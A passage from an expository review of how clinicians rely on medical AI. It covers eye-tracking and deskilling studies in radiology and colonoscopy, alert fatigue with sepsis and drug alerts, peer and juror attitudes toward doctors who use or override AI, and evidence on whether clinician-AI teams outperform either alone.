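Radiologists using AI can search less of an image and still read it more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and rested on the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is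 perfect.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was. But looking less at the unmarked parts of the breast helps radiologists only when the cancer is in a marked part. They could do worse on the few cancers the AI misses even if they do better on average, and the published summary doesn't report results for those cancers separately.

AI marks on chest X-rays seemed to make radiologists search more widely. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 films with boxes that imitated AI output, with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and then again without the boxes at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film in total and covered about ten percentage points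 more of the lungs.

This finding is less reassuring than it seems because the eye-tracking analysis left out films where the nodule had no box, which are the films where a wider search would matter most. The radiologists also read with boxes before reading without them, so some of the extra time may have come from being new to the task.

Matsumoto and colleagues do report how many nodules each radiologist found on the 12 films that had a nodule and no box at all:

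| | With boxes on other films | Without any boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Two of the three radiologists did no worse, but Radiologist 2 missed nearly everything. Radiologist 2 was also by far the fastest, with a median of about 5 seconds on correctly marked films compared with 13 to 15 for the others, and went along with the boxes, or their absence, on 95% of all films. Three people and 12 films provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that an average could hide a few clinicians who have largely left the search to the AI.

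The evidence for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, comes mainly from recordings. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed people with varying experience 29 video sequences, with and without AI that marks polyps (growths on the bowel wall). *Author commentary on Joel Troya et al* (2022) reports that with AI, viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. The AI spotted polyps faster than the viewers did, but it didn't make them significantly faster.

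Where a doctor looks during a live colonoscopy affects what she finds. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a trial with 400 patients in which some doctors received feedback on their gaze while withdrawing the camera. Those doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% for doctors working as usual. If AI narrows a doctor's gaze during live procedures, she could therefore miss some of the polyps that it fails to mark.

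### Clinicians as a safeguard

Regulators nevertheless expect clinicians to catch AI errors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it (BMJ Future Health, 2026). This "clinician in the loop" policy gives another monitoring task to people who are already short of time and attention.

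Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that clinician oversight of AI is a weak safeguard because human vigilance is unreliable. They want designers to build systems that help clinicians stay vigilant instead of assuming they will.

Psychological research suggests that people monitor a system poorly when its errors are rare, it behaves the same way for long periods, and other work competes for their attention. A reliable AI creates these conditions. Clinicians probably can't solve this by trying harder. Pesapane observes that people notice their own fatigue but not their own automation bias, so a radiologist may not realize that she has started to read faster.

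This is an argument against depending on clinicians alone, but their checks still help. If a program is wrong in 5 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor checks half of its output and catches 60% of the errors there, an average of 3.5 errors reach patients instead of 5. That protection is worth keeping. But a hospital that bought the program on the assumption that doctors would catch every error would have expected none to reach patients.

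### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Losing skill is more serious than losing vigilance, which a clinician can regain by deciding to look harder. Without the skill, she may look hard and still miss the problem. Researchers call this deskilling, and by mid-2026 many clinicians feared it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

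The most prominent evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking AI at the end of 2021. As part of a larger trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system.

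Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged more than 27 years' experience. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

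But the centres also changed in other ways over the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from the waiting list. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload could have affected the results. Doctors with more patients may have withdrawn the camera faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times.

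The later group also had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but its patients were slightly younger, and younger patients have far fewer adenomas. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 left the result almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 0.69). The adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

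A large part of the drop came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that chance could easily explain. Detection also fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best centres fell most, but it would explain the average drop across all four only if the months before AI were unusually good overall.

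On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly more than the 22.4% on days without it but less than the 28.4% before it was introduced. AI therefore looks helpful or harmful depending on the comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups had become worse at working without it.

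Something else, such as heavier workloads or healthier patients, may have lowered detection on all days, with AI making up for part of the drop. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need data from similar Polish centres that hadn't introduced AI. If detection fell there too in early 2022, AI probably wasn't the main cause.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain the result, because experienced doctors' skills would hardly change over such a short period. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if three months of part-time AI use undid 27 years of practice. A change in attention is more plausible. Doctors who have AI on some days may search on other days as though it were still there. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors became less motivated, less focused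 and less responsible when working without AI.

The decline in detection may not have extended to the most dangerous growths. Clinicians found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterward. Because these growths are rare, the study could have missed a moderate change.

### Norwegian colonoscopies after AI was gone

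*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, reports a different result. It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. At the start, seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

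Pedersen and colleagues counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results after AI differed clearly from its results before. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% largely disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had below-average detection rates at the start.

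A finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a fair amount of deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The study is some evidence against a loss as large as the one in Poland, but a loss half that size would be consistent with both results.

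The designs also answer different questions:

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 (of 5,013) |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After they had stopped using it |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, judged by eye |
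| Main threat to the result | Changes in patients and workload | Learning over time, few cases for some doctors |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the studies disagree. If doctors search less carefully on days without AI while they still have it on other days, but recover once it is gone, results would drop in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. The drop would then be a lapse in vigilance rather than a lasting loss of skill. But most hospitals that buy AI keep it, so the Polish study may be closer to what happens when a system breaks down for a day.

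Polyp size could also matter. Doctors who became careless might overlook mostly tiny polyps, which the Polish study counted but the Norwegian study did not. The number of advanced adenomas in Poland stayed stable, which fits this explanation, though neither study can confirm it.

The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the system and made little use of it. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it, and their steady results are weaker evidence about doctors who rely on AI heavily.

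The results for less experienced doctors are hard to interpret for another reason. These doctors might normally have improved between their first and last phases, which were about 17 months apart on average. If so, their lack of improvement could mean that AI slowed their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so there may have been little improvement to lose. Only a comparison group of trainees who never used AI could settle this.

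The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in doctors' detection rates without AI after their unit introduced it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. One observational study with a plausible rival explanation isn't enough to conclude that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a good reason to run a proper trial. Budzyń and colleagues call for one in which doctors switch between working with and without AI in random order.

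### Whether a lost skill would matter

Robert Wachter, one of the three critics of vigilance as a safeguard, is less sure that deskilling is a problem. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth reports his view that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs by eighteenth-century methods, but every doctor has a stethoscope, so patients are no worse off.

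If AI is always available and improves results, patients may not care how well their doctor would do without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill. A loss of unaided skill would outweigh a lasting gain of that kind only if the loss were large or doctors often had to work without AI.

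Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replies in the same article that AI, unlike older technologies, needs ongoing human supervision. Developers train an algorithm on data from one period, and it may perform worse as patients, equipment and practice change.

A loss of skill would make checking less worthwhile. A doctor's skill largely determines her chance of noticing a wrong output, which was 60% in the example. If years of reliance lowered that chance to 40%, a check that was worth three minutes of her time would be worth two. If a proper check takes two minutes, even a doctor who knows exactly how often the program errs would then have little reason to do one.

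## When clinicians trust AI too little, and how peers and courts affect reliance

False alarms come every day, and clinicians who get too many of them start to dismiss alerts without reading them. Researchers call this alert fatigue. Clinicians are tempted to skip alerts that are nearly always wrong, much as they are tempted to stop checking a program they have found reliable. Trust can also fall too low for other reasons, as when Danish family doctors discounted an unfamiliar AI, or when people gave up on a forecasting model after seeing it err.

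### Why a good alert is usually wrong

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 (2%) have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the alert flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct.

The program is still useful. An alert raises a patient's chance of sepsis from 2% to 14%, and only 4 of the 886 unflagged patients have it. But a doctor who answers the alerts gets about six false alarms for every real case. The chance that her next ten alerts are all false is 0.86 to the power of 10, or 22%. As with the X-ray program, she hears about false alarms far more often than about misses, so she mostly learns from experience that the alerts are usually false.

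Doctors can override most of these alerts and still trust them the right amount. If overriding an alert means not starting antibiotics, a doctor with perfect judgment would override 98 of the 114, or 86%.

Not looking at the patient is harder to defend. If each look takes five minutes, responding to all 114 alerts takes 570 minutes, or about 36 minutes for each of the 16 real cases. That seems a reasonable use of time for a condition that can kill. But if staff had already recognised 12 of those cases without the alerts, the checks take well over two hours for each of the other four, and on a busy night other patients may need that time more.

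The habit becomes harmful when it spreads to better alerts. Suppose the hospital adds a drug warning that is right 16 times out of 20 and appears in the same kind of pop-up. A doctor who has learned to close 95% of pop-ups unread will close about 15 of the 16 correct warnings. In Lee and See's terms, her distrust has poor specificity, because she distrusts pop-ups in general when only some of them deserve it.

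### What override rates can show

The largest recent count of overrides covers drug allergy alerts, an older, rule-based kind of alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) analysed all 101,492 such alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

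Many of the alerts were needless. In 90% of cases, the drug was only related to one on the patient's allergy list. In 52%, the patient had already received the same drug since the hospital recorded the allergy, presumably without much trouble. An expert reviewing the alerts might well have overridden most of them too.

But the prescribers hardly distinguished between the alerts:

| Type of alert | Overridden |
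|---|---|
| All allergy alerts | 98.9% |
| Exact match between the drug and the recorded allergy | 98.7% |
| Recorded reaction potentially life-threatening | 98.5% |
| Patient had received the drug before | 98.9% |
| No record that the patient had ever received it | 98.8% |

The last two rows are the most worrying. If doctors were overriding alerts because they knew the patient tolerated the drug, they should have hesitated more when there was no record of the patient taking it, although some patients may have taken it elsewhere and said so. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often see an alert coming and pick a meaningless reason to get past it. The most common recorded reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but it is not known how often doctors then took precautions.

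However, physicians may act on a warning even when they override it. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions. They said they would monitor the patient for the interaction in a third of the overrides and adjust the dose in another 27%, so those alerts worked if the physicians followed through.

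Clinicians can also be selective about which alerts they override. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% of the other 949. In Birmingham, by contrast, the patient's history made almost no difference.

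The override rate also stayed between 34% and 40% in all five years, with no sign of growing fatigue. These alerts were far rarer, at a few hundred a year, and each was based on the patient's genetic test results. The hospitals and drugs differed too, so the comparison can't prove that clinicians paid attention because the alerts were rare, but it suggests that alert fatigue isn't inevitable.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

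In 2018, the electronic health record company Epic Systems released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals went on to use. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations, compared with 7% overall, so an alert gave clinicians little reason to respond.

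These results differed from the company's own partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers didn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but they thought its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise and had little clinical meaning.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, in which the new version did better than the first at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version, so most alerts were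 still false. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the old one.

Real figures can come very close to the invented ones above. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Another Boston-area health system used a locally trained version with a lower threshold. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that this version flagged 82% of sepsis cases and that 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis.

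These percentages count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only 4% of the alerts were right. A nurse would remember how often the alerts were wrong, even if the hospital had bought the model because of its per-patient results.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. In the same study, muting for eight hours after each alert reduced the model's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. A patient who is going to develop sepsis often sets off an alert too early, and the muting suppresses the later, better-timed one. The drop may overstate the loss in practice, because a nurse who got the early alert might already be watching the patient.

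Nobody saw the model's output in either Boston study, so neither can show how clinicians respond to the alerts. They do show how much reason clinicians would have to ignore them. Some direct evidence that staff do so comes from *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, which mentions an earlier alert at the same institution that produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The designers chose a stricter threshold for its replacement and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, just short of their 80% target.

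An alert that finds fewer cases can help more patients if staff respond to it more often. In the example of 1,000 patients, an alert that finds 16 cases helps about 6 patients if staff respond to 40% of alerts. An alert that finds 12 cases helps about 10 if they respond to 80%.

### What colleagues think of a doctor who uses AI

A clinician's reliance on AI also depends on what other people will think of it. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, to each read one of three versions of a case in which a doctor treats a patient with diabetes. The doctor didn't use generative AI in the first version, used it as her main tool for the decision in the second, and used it to verify her decision in the third.

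| Doctor's use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Patient's overall experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify her decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main decision tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Presenting AI as a check removed just over half the loss in perceived competence. The same participants rated generative AI as slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7) and a version customised for their institution as more useful (4.96). They seem to have thought less of a colleague for using AI even though they thought it could help her.

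It makes sense to mark down the doctor who let AI lead, because some of the credit for her decision belongs to the software, so it shows less about her own skill. This explains less well why the doctor who only used AI to verify her plan lost a whole point, since she had made the decision herself. Participants may have inferred that she was unsure. Yang and colleagues cite research finding that asking for advice can make people look less competent even when it improves their decisions. Their study didn't include a doctor who verified her plan with a colleague or a textbook, so it's unclear how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

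The experiment has other limits. The survey invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those who finished the survey may have had stronger views than the rest. The experiment covered only one health system and one kind of patient. It ran in the summer of 2024, and the stigma may fade as AI becomes ordinary.

The public reacts similarly but less strongly. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's competence at 3.85 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.66 when she used it for diagnosis, and 3.71 when she used it only for administration. They were also less willing to make an appointment with her when she used AI.

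None of this has stopped doctors from using AI, as the AMA's survey shows, but it may well affect whether they admit it. A resident who presents a chatbot's diagnosis as her own avoids the penalty, but her supervisor then doesn't know there is a chatbot's answer to check.

### What jurors think of a doctor who overrides AI

In court, the danger lies in disagreeing. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors, who read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. They decided whether she had met her duty of care. The percentages below are the jurors who sided with the patient:

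| What jurors learned about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Jurors blamed her much more when AI had caught it. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms eliminated the extra blame in the brain bleed case but reduced it much less in the cancer case.

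A follow-up published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 varied how the radiologist worked. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case that 282 participants read. A patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags his brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient then gets a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleed and causes permanent brain damage.

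Of 142 participants, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's flag in view. Only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when she had read it first without AI and then again with it. (One sentence in AJMC's article reverses this result, but the figures are clear.) The second group's share is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so reading twice seems to have cancelled the penalty for overriding the AI.

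Jurors may have reasoned that a radiologist who looks twice is taking more care, which is reasonable and legally relevant. But her error and the patient's injury were the same whether she looked once or twice.

These participants answered an online questionnaire, whereas jurors in a real trial hear hours of testimony and deliberate together. A real jury might also be better informed about the AI's error rate, if the defence raises it.

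It would matter a great deal, because lawsuits are a biased sample of a doctor's overrides. If a doctor dismissed all 114 sepsis alerts from the earlier example, she would be right in 98 cases, and nobody would be harmed or sue. Any lawsuit would have to come from the other 16. Jurors would therefore see a doctor who ignored a correct warning, and unless someone told them about the 98 false ones, they might assume that such warnings are usually correct.

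### When AI departs from standard care

A radiologist who misses a bleed has made a factual error, but treatment decisions are less clear-cut, and AI can recommend an unusual treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the woman's doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

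Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, but judge her about the same either way when the advice is non-standard. Sorting their averages by the dose the patient actually got gives a simpler picture:

| Dose given | US adults: AI had recommended it | US adults: AI had advised against it | German physicians: AI had recommended it | German physicians: AI had advised against it |
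|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

("Advised against it" here means the AI had recommended the other dose.) Among US adults, the AI's backing added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and standard care added 0.29. A doctor who rejects the AI's advice to give a non-standard dose therefore loses 0.42 points and gains 0.29, which roughly cancel out. German physicians gave the AI's backing most weight when the dose was unusual, but the exact effect sizes are uncertain because the 248 physicians were spread over four versions.

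Raters in both countries thus judged the doctor more favorably when the AI agreed. The differences were modest, and most ratings were above the middle of the scale. The ratings cover only one case and are not court verdicts.

### Two pressures, neither about accuracy

Colleagues' opinions give doctors a reason not to be seen using AI, while the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason not to be seen disagreeing with it. Neither pressure depends much on whether the AI is right about the patient. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins rated the doctor without being told how accurate her tool was, and jurors took accuracy into account only when they were given the figures.

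Whether a clinician worries more about being sued or about looking incompetent probably depends on the tool. An X-ray program's marks may stay on file with the film, where a lawyer can find them later. A radiologist who is fairly sure that a mark is a rib may still order a CT scan, since a needless scan is less likely to end in court than a missed tumour. She makes this commission error knowingly, so better knowledge of the program's accuracy wouldn't prevent it. A question typed into a chatbot is easier to keep private, so the fear of looking incompetent may matter more with chatbots.

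These predictions about clinicians' behaviour come from experiments that measured only onlookers' opinions. None of the experiments followed clinicians to see whether they hid their use of AI or deferred to it against their own judgment. If clinicians do these things, how much they rely on AI is an even poorer guide to how much they trust it than it already seemed.

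## Whether clinicians and AI together outperform either alone

A hospital that buys an AI system usually hopes that clinicians will catch the AI's mistakes and that the AI will catch theirs. If this works, the two together outperform either alone, which researchers call complementarity. It is a demanding test of how well clinicians calibrate their trust, because those who trust the AI too little reject good advice, and those who accept everything it suggests can't do better than the AI alone.

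### What the clinician has to add

In the thousand invented cases from the section on measurement, the team gets 800 + 160p − 60q cases right. Here p is the share the clinician adopts of the 160 AI answers that would correct her, and q is the share she adopts of the 60 that would mislead her. The AI alone gets 900, so the team beats it only if

160p − 60q > 100.

The same condition is 60(1 − q) > 160(1 − p), where the left side is the number of AI errors she corrects and the right side is the number of correct answers she overrules. To do better than the AI alone, she has to reject wrong advice at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which she rejects right advice (160 divided by 60).

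Beating the clinician alone is far easier, because 160p only has to be greater than 60q, which would be true even if she accepted advice at random. A study that finds AI made doctors more accurate may therefore not show whether the doctors added anything to the AI.

The bar also rises as the AI improves. Suppose the clinician stays 80% accurate on her own, would be right in 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, and always adopts 90% of the AI's corrections and half of its wrong answers:

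| AI's accuracy | AI wrong, clinician right | AI right, clinician wrong | Team accuracy | Difference from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 cases | 120 cases | 84.8% | +4.8 points |
| 90% | 60 cases | 160 cases | 91.4% | +1.4 points |
| 95% | 30 cases | 180 cases | 94.7% | −0.3 points |
| 99% | 6 cases | 196 cases | 97.3% | −1.7 points |

Her judgment is equally good in every row. A better AI leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule, so the same habits that helped at 90% accuracy do harm at 95%. To improve on the 99% AI, she would have to reject wrong advice about 33 times as often as right advice. She could do this if the few remaining errors are bizarre, such as a diagnosis of prostate cancer in a woman, because she may catch nearly all of them, but she may catch fewer than before if they are subtle.

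### The pooled evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

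That average combines two opposite results. Teams scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single research group, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
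|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The possible gain from combining people and AI was about the same in both tasks. If people's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, 14 or 15 points above the better partner alone. People achieved most of that gain with the birds and none of it with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This hypothesis fits the condition above.

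Most of these experiments were not about medicine, and nearly all predate the spread of LLMs. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so other ways of dividing the work may not produce the same losses.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached similar conclusions within medicine. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) adds that the teams did not outperform the AI alone. Many teams may still have beaten both, but some of those wins would have come from luck, since a team that is no better than its AI will sometimes come out ahead in a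 small study.

The pooled evidence for LLMs is thin. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Only two could be combined on overall scores for diagnosis and management. In those two, clinicians with an LLM scored on average 4.9 points higher than clinicians without one. A further study's result might fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so the average is a poor guide to what another hospital should expect.

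Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped expert and non-expert clinicians about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. Non-experts often have more to gain from AI because it outperforms them by more, but for the same reason they are the least likely to do better with the AI than it does alone.

### Where teams have beaten both partners

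Some clinicians follow AI advice selectively enough that the two together outperform either alone. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists classified lesions in 504 videos from real colonoscopies, with and without AI. With the AI's help, they did better than they did without it and better than the AI did alone. Its advice influenced them more when it was right (an odds ratio of 3.48) than when it was wrong (1.85). An endoscopist who was otherwise equally likely to choose the AI's answer or another would therefore choose the AI's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. The endoscopists were still misled fairly often, but the difference was large enough for the advice to improve their overall performance. It probably helped that they could see the same lesion as the AI and were used to judging such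 lesions by eye.

Combining several separate opinions can make clinicians and AI together more accurate than either alone, without anyone having to decide whether the AI is wrong. Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote among the three would be right 92.8% of the time. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone. It attributes this to people and AI making different kinds of error, which cancel out.

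The 92.8% is optimistic, because everyone tends to get the same difficult cases wrong. In the invented table, clinician and AI are both wrong in 40 cases, twice as many as if their errors were unrelated. A vote also needs several doctors to look at every case, which few emergency departments can manage at night.

### Two trials with the same cases

The best-known disappointing result comes from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ordinary ChatGPT as well as their usual resources. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

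Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% for those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-4's score came from three attempts at the six cases, and its adjusted lead of 16 points over physicians without AI has a confidence interval from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians who used it had to write their own. The scoring rewarded thorough written reasoning as well as the right diagnosis, which suits an LLM because it can write out the evidence for and against a diagnosis in seconds.

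Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), kept the cases and scoring but changed how physicians and AI worked together. Their 70 physicians pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, so the AI always had all the information and gave its own analysis. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other wrote down their own answers before consulting it. The system then set the two analyses side by side, pointed out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians could argue with it before giving a final answer.

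| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (means) |
|---|---|---|
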